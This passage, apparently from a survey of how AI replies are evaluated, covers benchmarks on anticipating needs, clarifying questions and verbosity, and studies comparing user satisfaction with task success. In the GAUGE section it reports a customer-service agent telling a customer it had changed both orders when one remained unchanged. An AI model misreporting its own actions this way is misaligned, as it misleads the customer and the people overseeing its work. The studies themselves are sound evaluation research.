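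One user asks what goes into a design review package for a small streetscape, and mentions that the coordinator is away. The absence implies that nobody is looking after the unfinished drainage notes and that the schedule may slip, and the assistant must act on this to pass. Qwen3.5-397B passed by suggesting that the user label the drawings "preliminary" and warn the client about the timetable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned the coordination problem but mostly returned the requested checklist, and was rated partial. Replies fail if they only carry out the request, ignore the detail, invent something or end with a general offer of help.

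There are three kinds of tests. Early in a conversation, the model has to infer a need from one detail. Later, it has to infer a need by combining several details. Near the end, the user signals that the task is finished, and the model has to offer a useful next step based on something the user said earlier. The table gives the percentage of tests each model passed in April 2026. Newer models have appeared since.

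| Model | One detail | Several details | After completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 | 51.4 | 15.4 | 48.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 47.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 53.2 | 13.1 | 44.9 |
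| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 50.6 | 18.3 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 48.3 | 10.5 | 42.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.7 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7 | 37.9 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.4 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 10.3 |

Pass rates on the first two kinds of test largely track general ability. Across the 16 models, they have average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with scores on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. For tests after completion, the average correlation is only 0.51. Kimi K2.6 comes close to GPT-5.5 on several of the standard benchmarks and beats it on one coding test, but passes only a fifth as many tests after completion. Differences in the models' habits probably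 explain part of this gap.

Harfi and colleagues had a model classify 1,079 of the failures after completion, which came from eight models. In 44% the reply was a polite sign-off with no substance, and in 45% it repeated finished work. For GPT-5.5, repetition made up 69% of these failures. A reply can therefore be too long and still fail to anticipate what the user needs.

GPT-5.4 served as both planner and judge, which could favour GPT-5.5. When other models judged seven of the assistants on 50 conversations, GPT-5.5 still led after completion. However, its lead in weighted score, which counts a partial as half a pass, shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and to 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. Both judges ranked Qwen3.5-397B first overall. Human ratings moderately support GPT-5.4's labels. On 45 replies with at least three human ratings, GPT-5.4 matched the majority 64% of the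 time, and only three replies got a pass from one side and a fail from the other.

Harfi and colleagues also tested whether people want this kind of help. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric and had it rewrite its finished replies. Eight raters preferred the new version in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. But the form asked which reply was "more helpful and proactive", which encourages raters to reward proactivity for its own sake, and the researchers did not match the replies for length. The general pass criteria also do not penalise surplus text, so a reply with one good suggestion among ten pointless ones could still pass.

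### When anticipation saves the user nothing

ProActEval, a benchmark built by Hu and colleagues, tests whether anticipating users' needs reduces their effort. It has 200 invented scenarios in 40 fields, from tax filing to museum collections. Each contains an ordered list of needs, some of which the researchers mark as predictable from earlier ones. For example, an employee who learns that the company adds to retirement contributions will probably want to know how to enrol. A simulated user raises the needs in order and skips any that the assistant has already covered. "User effort" is the number of turns in which the user has to ask.

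Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with their system, ProAct, which uses the time between messages to predict needs and look up facts. ProAct reduced average user effort from 9.14 turns to 8.08 and the share of unsupported claims from 13.2% to 9.5%. A version that searched between messages without predicting needs reduced average effort only to 9.04 turns.

These averages include many cases with no saving. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 of the 200 scenarios, but user effort did not fall in 82 of those 192. Hu and colleagues explain that the information sometimes came too late, or the user would have asked for it in the same turn anyway.

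Anticipating more needs does not reliably help the user more. In a scenario about appealing against an insurance decision, ProAct anticipated 20% of the predictable needs, and user effort fell from 10 turns to 7. In a scenario about planning conservation work at a museum, it anticipated 30%, but user effort rose from 9 turns to 10, and it met only 7 of the 14 needs, while the ordinary assistant met all 14. Hu and colleagues suggest that unrequested information can change the course of a conversation or take up space needed for the user's actual questions.

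Volunteering help more often does not necessarily anticipate more needs. An adapted version of an earlier system, ProactiveAgent, proposed an unrequested task on 70% of its turns but anticipated 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, compared with 703 for ProAct.

Awarding a point for each need foreseen would rank the museum conversation above the insurance one. It makes more sense to raise the effectiveness score only when anticipating a need brings the user closer to the goal. User effort is also an incomplete measure, because it counts turns but not reading time. An extra paragraph that saves one question counts as a gain however long it takes to read, and a simulated user never gets tired of reading.

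### Asking for what is missing

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, VagueBench, from real requests to a commercial assistant, keeping 4,930 that were complete enough to answer. They then removed information step by step. For example, a request to summarize an article's economic implications in five bullet points becomes "Help me work on this article". A simulated user has the missing details and reveals each one only if the model asks about it.

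The researchers tested seven models on vague versions of 250 requests. When only the goal was unclear, the models asked a question in 0.8% to 8.8% of cases. When details were missing too, they asked in 1.2% to 10.8% of cases, and GPT-5.4 asked most often. Two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of 100 vague requests called for a question. They could see what was missing because they had the complete requests too, which probably raised their figures but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

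The benchmark also gives the final answer an F1 score against what the user wanted. Unsupported assumptions lower its precision, and omissions lower its recall. The score is useful for judging length because a model cannot do well by covering every possibility.

Getting models to ask questions at the right time is harder than getting them to ask more. When Qwen3.5-27B was instructed to ask questions, the share of the vaguest requests it asked about rose from 2.0% to 47.2%, but it also asked about 42.8% of complete requests, where a question only wastes the user's time. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for each question, based on how much information the question obtains and how good the final answer is likely to be, minus a fixed penalty for every turn. After training, the model asked about 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of complete ones, and its F1 score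 on the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

The simulated user is more cooperative than many real users, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. The benchmark also classifies every first reply as either asking or answering. It has no separate category for a reply that gives a provisional answer and then asks one question, which a busy person would often want.

Huang and colleagues studied longer writing tasks from a collection of 519 task templates by 266 professionals. They showed the assistant the goal and the input but hid the procedure and the required format. The assistant could ask up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the text. A model judge then scored the text by the share of listed requirements it met. When Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, asked the questions, the score was 0.50 before training and 0.65 after. When GPT-4o asked them, it was 0.51. The score has no equivalent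 of precision, so surplus text does not lower it.

The training reward was also crude. A question earned 1 if answering it required any of the hidden information, and 0 otherwise, regardless of how much the answer would improve the text. For a maths lesson plan, one of the trained model's questions began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which a teacher might reasonably expect the chatbot to work out. Three annotators still preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini by 62% to 20%, but Huang and colleagues had told them to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session. Questions that help a busy user finish a task may be quite different.

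### Which needs are worth the words

Every need a model addresses adds text, either in the answer or as a question. A rubric that rewards only completeness favours the long reply about mould, including its history of grout, while one that rewards only brevity favours a reply that omits the warning as well as the padding. The rubric therefore has to specify which unstated needs are likely or serious enough to address.

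ProAct has a threshold of this kind. It gives each predicted need four ratings from 0 to 100, for relevance to the user, gaps in what the system already knows, added value and timeliness. It prepares material only if the ratings average at least 60. In one example, a user has scheduled a project review for the next morning. Slides get 95, 80, 90 and 95, an average of 90, so ProAct prepares them. An agenda checklist gets 70, 35, 40 and 70, an average of about 54, so ProAct does not prepare it yet.

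Before this step, however, ProAct discards any predicted need with confidence below 0.6. That may be sensible for slides, but it would be a bad rule for warnings. Far fewer than 60% of people who clean with bleach will mix it with vinegar, but a warning against doing so is still worth including. The decision to include a need has to depend on the stakes as well as the likelihood.

A simple estimate can combine the share of readers who need an addition with the time it saves them. Suppose people read four words a second, so a 20-word addition takes every reader 5 seconds. If it saves those who need it a 60-second follow-up question, it is worthwhile when more than 5/60 of readers, or about 8%, need it. A tip about brushes of that length that helps 2% of readers saves an average of 1.2 seconds per reader, so it isn't worth including. Now suppose that without a 20-word warning, one reader in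 1,000 would breathe in chlorine gas and lose eight hours (28,800 seconds). Even counting only time, the warning saves an average of 28.8 seconds per reader, nearly six times as long as it takes to read.

The numbers are rough, but whoever writes the rubric can make the estimate once for each question and list the results. For the mould question, the bleach warning would be essential, a sentence on ventilation optional and the history of grout surplus. Raters would then not each have to guess what an imaginary user might need.

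The estimate holds only if people read as far as the addition. Ten additions that each pass the test take 50 seconds to read, and someone who stops halfway misses the last five, so the serious ones should come first.

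## Efficiency: how to tell when an answer is too long

Efficiency covers all the effort a reader spends getting what they need from a reply. Reading time is the easiest to estimate, but the reader also has to find the relevant part, decide whether to trust it, and ask again if something is missing. Reducing one kind of effort can increase another.

The company running the model pays for computing by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so a longer reply costs it more. It also pays for hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before answering and that users normally don't see. A model might use 5,000 tokens of reasoning to produce the one-word answer "Jupiter", and the reader would have to wait but would have only one word to read. Some researchers rate surplus reasoning. For example, *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge the steps in written-out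 reasoning about mental health. Such ratings don't show whether the answer itself is too long.

### What a reply costs its reader

People read chatbot text at roughly 257 words a minute. This figure comes from *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), in which Cekini, Biondi and colleagues trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word. They applied it to 496 articles written by people and to a language model's rewrites of those articles. The predicted time was 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals, probably because the rewrites used longer and rarer words. The rewrites still took slightly less time overall because they were shorter. Real reading is a little slower, since these figures exclude the time the eyes spend moving between words.

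How easily readers find what they need depends on where it is in the answer as well as how much text surrounds it. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) cites research suggesting that surplus information, even when correct, adds mental effort because readers have to work out what to ignore. The paper does not measure this effort itself. Reordering an answer can help without shortening it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, OpenAI said that a February 2026 update put the most important information first in answers to advice and how-to questions.

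Checking a reply may be hardest when it is very short or very long. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged 15 chatbot replies to reasoning questions. Seven of the replies reached a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length replies, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and with only seven wrong replies across three lengths, the particular questions may explain some of the difference. The longest reply had only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

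Spending less time on a reply is not always a gain. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a chatbot's reply, or 55.0 seconds if they had first answered clarifying questions. But those who had answered questions spent no longer on replies that broke one of their requirements than on replies that met them all, so they may have been checking less carefully.

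An incomplete or confusing reply can lead to an extra turn. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched more than 84,000 real ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health for messages in which users repeated an earlier request or said that a reply had confused them. Longer replies were not consistently worse. Among short replies, those with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as replies grew longer. The method misses users who gave up without asking again.

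### Length, verbosity and information density

Length is the number of words or characters in a reply, while verbosity is text that could be cut without loss to the user. Under a rubric in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a long response full of useful content is not verbose, and a short one with little content is empty rather than concise.

Suppose someone with a flat tyre asks how to change it and gets a 250-word reply. The reply explains where to place the jack, and says to loosen the wheel nuts before lifting the car and to tighten them in a star pattern. If this driver needs every step, the reply is long but not verbose.

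Suppose a traveller asks about the last train and gets this reply: "Great question! Lots of travellers wonder about this one. The last train leaves at 23:40 from platform 4." The reply is short, but the first nine of its 18 words are unnecessary preamble. The preamble takes about two seconds to read, so a rater who considers only the total time may not notice it.

The same text can also be surplus for one user and necessary for another, so verbosity, like usability, depends on the context of use. For example, someone using Git, a program that records changes to code, might ask how to undo the last saved change without losing their work. An experienced programmer needs only one command, but a beginner also needs to know where to type it, what it does and when it could cause trouble for colleagues. Wang, Bilal and Zaman point to the expertise-reversal effect, the finding that explanations that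 help novices can be redundant or even harmful for people who know more.

Even for beginners, though, length itself doesn't help. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies from an AI tutor. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. The most confused students may have received the longest replies, so this does not prove that shorter ones would have helped.

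Information density is the amount of information per word. Wang, Bilal and Zaman estimate it by dividing the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives by the number of other words. This measures how compressed the wording is, not how useful it is to the reader. For example, someone about to clean mouldy grout needs to read "Do not mix it with vinegar" but not "Medieval builders filled joints with lime mortar", yet the first sentence scores 1 and the second scores 6.

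### Measuring surplus text

The short, complete reply about bathroom mould has 26 words. Suppose the long one, with its biology and history, has 400. At 233.4 milliseconds a word, the short reply takes 6 seconds to read and the long one 93. If the warning about vinegar starts 300 words into the long reply, someone reading from the beginning needs 70 seconds to reach it.

The formulas below turn the difference into a score in several ways. *L* is the length of the reply being rated, and *B* is the length of a minimal sufficient answer, here the 26-word reply. *R* is the length of a reference text, such as 80 words of instructions on a bottle of bleach. *Q* is a quality score from 1 to 5, and *C* is the number of words a person would cut, here assumed to be 320.

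| Measure | Formula | Result for the long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words beyond a minimal answer | max(0, *L* − *B*) | 374 words |
| Ratio to a reference text | *L* ÷ *R* | 5.0 |
| Score adjusted for length | *Q* ÷ log₂ *L* | 0.58 |
| Share that could be cut | *C* ÷ *L* | 80% |

Counting words beyond a minimal answer is simple, but the minimal answer may not take the reader the least effort. The 26-word reply doesn't explain how much to dilute the bleach. Another 20 words about dilution could save many readers a follow-up question, yet this measure would count all 20 as surplus.

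The ratio of an answer's length to that of a reference text has a similar weakness, because it depends on how long the reference is and who it was written for. It also doesn't show what the extra words contain.

Dividing quality by length can reward bad answers, just as dividing effectiveness by time favoured the quick reply that left the egg undercooked. Using the logarithm of length softens the penalty for long replies, since each doubling adds only 1 to the divisor, but bad short replies can still score well. The 12-word reply without the vinegar warning, rated 2 for effectiveness, gets 0.56, almost the same as the long, safe reply. The two-word reply "Clean it", with a quality score of 1, gets 1.00, close to the short, complete reply's 1.06. This kind of score is useful only for comparing replies that are already good enough.

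Asking people what could be cut is the measure closest to the definition of verbosity. They can mark individual words, which shows where the surplus is, or give an overall rating. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* includes a judge prompt for rating whether a response uses more words than needed, fewer, or about the right number, which can also catch replies that are too short. But people often disagree about brevity, so a useful check is to give the shortened reply to someone else and see whether they can still complete the task.

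An automated version called ConCISE generates compressed versions of an answer and has a model check that they preserve its meaning. This catches repetition and loose wording, but it doesn't consider what the user needs. If an answer included a history of grout that the user didn't need, ConCISE could shorten it to two sentences instead of removing it.

### Questions that need only one line

The most direct test of surplus text is YapBench, which Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* It measures how far replies exceed a minimal answer, using 304 English prompts of three types:

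- 60 vague or empty messages, such as "error", "ok", "42" or a row of emojis, which call for a short question or acknowledgement
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*
- 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file

The researchers wrote a minimal answer for each prompt and shortened it until any further cut would make it wrong or unclear. The minimal answer to the question about *1984* is "George Orwell". They rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. The review was internal, so the answers reflect the researchers' idea of a typical user.

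A reply's YapScore is the number of characters beyond the minimal answer, or zero if the reply is no longer than that. In one example, the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on impurities scores 146. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores on the three types of prompt. The researchers excluded hidden reasoning wherever they could separate it, and calculated the price of surplus tokens as a separate measure.

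They tested 76 models, counting a model twice if they ran it with reasoning both on and off. The table shows a selection, using the reasoning-off result where they tested both. All figures are in surplus characters.

| Model | Vague or empty message | Simple fact | One-line command | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
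| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

Assuming about six characters per word, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average surplus takes a second to read and GLM-4.5's takes nearly a minute. Small differences in the index mean little, because the margins of error for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are between 17 and 29 characters.

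Requests for one-line commands produced the largest surplus for 50 of the 76 entries. When asked for the Git command that shows the current status, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command, then explained it, showed sample output and listed variations. But the pattern varied by model, which a single verbosity score would not show. GPT-5 was almost perfectly brief on simple facts and wordy when a message was vague, while Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" by listing the number's significance in fiction, chemistry, baseball and computing before asking what the user wanted.

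Newer models had a weak tendency to write more. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and surplus was 0.21. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index of all. Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. Qwen-Plus's index rose from 267 to 800, DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 426 to 215, and GPT-5.2's hardly changed.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, because the researchers considered the factual and coding prompts easy for almost any model, so a short wrong answer would get a perfect score. It also counts every addition as surplus, even one that anticipates what a reader needs. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. The researchers list this as an example of verbosity, but a reader who expected the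 Sahara might otherwise assume the answer was wrong. The benchmark also has no prompts that need a long answer, so a model that answered everything in one line could rank first. The researchers plan to add some such prompts.

All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* announced a new default model for ChatGPT in May 2026 and promised more concise answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* reports about 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines. Shortening a 200-word answer by that much would save about 14 seconds of reading. But a lower word count doesn't show whether the missing words were surplus. Comparing the new answers with YapBench's minimal answers would give a better indication, at least for simple questions.

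### Answers compared with a surgical guideline

For more complex questions, researchers can compare a reply's length with that of a text experts have already written. Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, did this with a German guideline on when to replace an arthritic hip. They derived 26 questions from it, each matching one recommendation, and put them to five AI systems. They divided the number of words in each answer by the number in the recommendation, which averaged 27.8.

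Three orthopaedic surgeons agreed on two scores for each answer, from 1 to 4 for accuracy and from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, without knowing which system had written it.

| System | Average words | Ratio to guideline | Accuracy (1–4) | Comprehensiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus Premium | 32.4 | 1.29 | 2.54 | 3.04 |
| Gemini Advanced | 40.0 | 1.59 | 3.08 | 3.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.88 |
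| GPT-4 | 62.1 | 2.53 | 3.62 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 3.19 | 3.69 | 4.31 |

The researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and February 2025, and companies have since retired or replaced several of the model versions. The figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how much current models write.

The ratios are sensitive to short reference texts. GPT-4o's 3.19 is the average of 26 separate ratios, whereas dividing its average answer length by the guideline's average length gives 2.80. The recommendations on reducing a patient's risk factors averaged 20.1 words, and GPT-4o's answers averaged 94.8, nearly five times as many. Alalman and colleagues note that guideline recommendations are deliberately concise and that the ratio does not measure usability. A surgeon may need only the recommendation, but a patient may also need the terms explained.

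The surgeons rated longer answers as more accurate. Each doubling of length multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy score by about 16, or by about 10 after allowing for which system wrote the answer. This analysis was exploratory, and the result has at least two possible explanations. Longer answers had more room for the guideline's content, and Consensus Premium, the system with the shortest answers, often left out or simplified core recommendations. The surgeons could also see how long each answer was, and length itself can sway raters.

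GPT-4 used 20% fewer words than GPT-4o and scored almost the same for accuracy, so length was not the whole explanation. A ratio close to 1 did not indicate a good answer either, because the system closest to the guideline's length was the least accurate. GPT-4o wrote an average of 50 words more than the guideline, but the ratio cannot show how many of those words were unnecessary. Someone would have to read the answers and mark what to cut.

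## Satisfaction: what it measures and how far it tracks success

People can be satisfied with a reply that doesn't help them. Someone with mouldy grout may be happy with the short instructions until they mix bleach with vinegar and produce toxic gas. Several recent studies suggest that satisfaction doesn't track success reliably enough for researchers to ask users how they felt instead of checking outcomes, though some of the evidence is weaker than its headline figures imply.

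### Whose satisfaction, and with what

Researchers use the word "satisfaction" both for ratings by the person who asked the question and for guesses by onlookers or model judges.

*UXBench* (2026) contains 71,584 conversations in which users of Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings come from the people who asked the questions, but they leave out users who didn't click.

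Surveys of products cover much more than answers. For *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, Lewis and Sauro asked 153 Americans about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. On a 100-point scale that combines ease of use with usefulness, Gemini scored 84.5, ChatGPT 81.5 and Claude 77.3. Users found all three easier to use than useful. Their complaints included inaccurate and shallow answers, but also slow processing and the limits of free accounts, which changing the text of a reply would not fix.

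Such surveys disagree on which product people like best. Gemini led the American Customer Satisfaction Index in March 2026 with a score of 76, against 73 for ChatGPT and Claude (ACSI, *AI Platforms*, 2026). But Claude led a YouGov survey that ran from March to July, with a net score of 56.2 to Gemini's 46.5 (TechRadar, *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, 2026). YouGov included former users, whose opinions probably differ from current users'. A developer can't tell from either survey which replies to shorten.

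### PARADISE: success minus costs

The best-known attempt to explain satisfaction with a conversation is *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a method for comparing telephone services that understood speech. One train timetable service completed more requests than another, but its conversations were about twice as long. Nobody could say which was better without knowing how much callers valued success relative to brevity.

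PARADISE estimates this from callers' own ratings, in four steps:

1. **Measure success.** Researchers list the facts that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the two cities and the departure time, and compare the facts exchanged with the correct ones. They express the match as kappa (κ), which corrects for chance.
2. **Count the costs.** These can include the number of turns, the time taken, or the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings.
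3. **Put everything on one scale.** For each measure, researchers subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. A call with 23 utterances, where the average is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, scores −0.83.
4. **Find the weights.** Callers rate their satisfaction, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings from success and costs.

The result is a formula for performance:

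Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* × N(*cᵢ*)

Here N is the rescaling in step 3, α is the weight of success, each *cᵢ* is a cost and each *wᵢ* is its weight. The symbol Σ means the weighted costs are added together.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 callers. System A is more successful than system B, with an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls contain an average of 27 repair turns, against about 10. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System A is 0.24 standard deviations above average for success and 0.69 above average for repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. System B scores higher, at 0.44, because the callers in the example minded repairs more than they valued success.

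Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to tasks or users other than those that produced them. They also point out that their measure of success ignores unrequested help. A system that suggests an express train gets no more credit than one that offers a slow local train, even though the better suggestion may take more words.

A deeper problem is that the method treats satisfaction as the goal. A caller who is given the wrong departure time, for example, may still be satisfied with the call. If callers can't tell whether the system succeeded, success will hardly affect their ratings, and the regression will give it little weight.

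### Developers who agreed with wrong answers

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, applied PARADISE to GitHub Copilot, a modern coding assistant. They recruited 49 programmers to use Copilot to check iTrust, a medical records system built for testing, against 148 requirements derived from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Copilot had to assess how far iTrust met each requirement, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had already agreed on the correct answers.

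The programmers rated their agreement with each part of Copilot's assessment on a four-point scale, where 3 meant "agree".

| Part of the assessment | Programmers' agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether iTrust meets the requirement | 3.27 | F1 of 0.381 |
| Explanation | 3.31 | Text similarity of 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | F1 of 0.203 |

Agreement was highest for the location of the code, where Copilot did very badly. One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot cited a file for resetting passwords, and the programmer strongly agreed. The file name looks right, and only someone who knows the difference and opens the file would object.

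The F1 score of 0.203 is a little odd. The researchers also report a precision of 0.151 and a recall of 0.142 for code locations, and an F1 score based on the same cases can't exceed about 0.15. With either figure, Copilot was usually wrong about where in the code to look.

For the PARADISE analysis, the researchers kept 34 dialogues after removing 15 of low quality, and used 32 of them in the regression. They began with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and repeatedly removed the least significant until only three remained:

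- **Words per response:** −0.583
- **Turns in which the assistant supplied information:** −0.485
- **Turns in which the assistant took the initiative:** +0.422

These coefficients are in standard deviations. In more familiar units, an extra 105 words per response went with a drop of about 2 points in a satisfaction score that ranged from 20 to 37. The final formula did not include task success.

This is weak evidence that users want short answers and some anticipation. With 32 dialogues and 21 predictors, there are only about one and a half dialogues per predictor. If 21 unrelated measures each had a 5% chance of appearing to matter, at least one would do so about 66% of the time. Choosing predictors by their significance and then reporting the significance of those chosen also makes them look more certain than they are.

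The negative weight on supplying information may reflect the number of turns rather than the information itself. Copilot supplied information in about 91% of turns, so the count of these turns correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues could keep only one of the two, and they dropped the total. The negative weight could therefore support advice to finish in fewer turns just as well as it supports their advice not to "dump information".

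Only 36 turns in all 34 dialogues showed initiative, and 12 of them came from a single dialogue, so one contented programmer could account for much of the coefficient for initiative. Other evidence points the same way, though. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), developers whose assistant took the initiative found it more helpful than developers with the ordinary assistant found theirs. They didn't feel more productive, with both groups averaging 3.8 out of 5.

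Task success was the last of the 18 predictors dropped from the regression, with a p-value of 0.134, so the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The measure of task success is also unclear. Its values run from 0.55 to 1.80, although kappa can't exceed 1, and its average of 0.95 is odd given Copilot's low F1 scores. The gap between agreement and accuracy is better evidence than the regression that users failed to notice errors.

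The researchers warn against training an assistant to maximise their formula, because they expect this would make its inaccurate answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Pleasant conversations that failed

A larger study, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), examined customer service agents, which are AI systems that can change orders and bookings as well as talk about them. Language models played customers with different temperaments, such as impatient, anxious or terse. After each conversation, mostly automatic checks, for example of the final state of the shop's database, determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

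Three people then read 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes, and rated from 1 to 7 how satisfying each one felt. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying, meaning 5 or higher, and 23 of those had failed. That failure rate of 57.5% was almost the same as the 57.3% for the whole sample, so a satisfying rating did not help predict whether a conversation had succeeded. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better predictors.

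In one conversation, a customer wanted to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent confirmed the customer's identity, listed the options and said it had made both changes. The panel rated the conversation 5.5 on average. But one of the orders had not been changed, and a reader could not tell this from the conversation.

The study's design explains much of this result. The panel saw only the messages, so it could not tell when a message falsely said that an order had been changed, and its instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics. The sample was also unusual because it included agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, yet its average rating of 4.64 was higher than that of all but one of the eight working versions. Finally, 40 conversations is a small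 sample. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among satisfying conversations runs from about 42% to 71%, so a modest link between satisfaction and success could have escaped notice.

For single conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success, but for averages they do not. They also had a model judge rate how each conversation felt, again from the visible messages alone, for 25 versions of agents from six companies. Ranking the agents by this judge's average ratings gives a correlation of about 0.84 with their success rates, because capable agents tend to be both pleasant and successful.

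The information a judge receives makes a large difference to how well its verdicts track success. Another model judge received the customer's goal and the agent's actions as well as the messages, and was told to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% for the judge that saw only messages and 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, even the better-informed judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs.

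### Agreeing with onlookers and agreeing with users

The model judges in this study were excellent by the usual test, which is agreement with human ratings. Satisfaction ratings from Claude Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.846 with the panel's, and those from GPT-5.5 at 0.827, about as closely as the people on the panel agreed with each other. With results like these, a company could reasonably say it had validated its judge against human ratings, even if the judge's ratings could not show whether customers got what they came for.

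The panel members were also not the customers, and agreement is much lower when the ratings come from the people who made the requests. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, 90 Chinese users planned recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill, and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 6,474 of these ratings with scores from several automatic judges.

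| Method | Correlation with the user's own rating |
|---|---|
| Model judges with no information about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Reusing the same user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 |
| Model judge with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 |

A user's past rating of something similar predicted their satisfaction better than a model's evaluation of the reply without information about the user. Part of the reason is that some people rate generously and others strictly. The best method adjusts for this by matching its scores to the spread of each user's past ratings. Its summary of the user also describes what separated the replies they had found barely acceptable from those they had disliked. Even so, a correlation of 0.36 means that the judge accounts for only about 13% of the variation in satisfaction.

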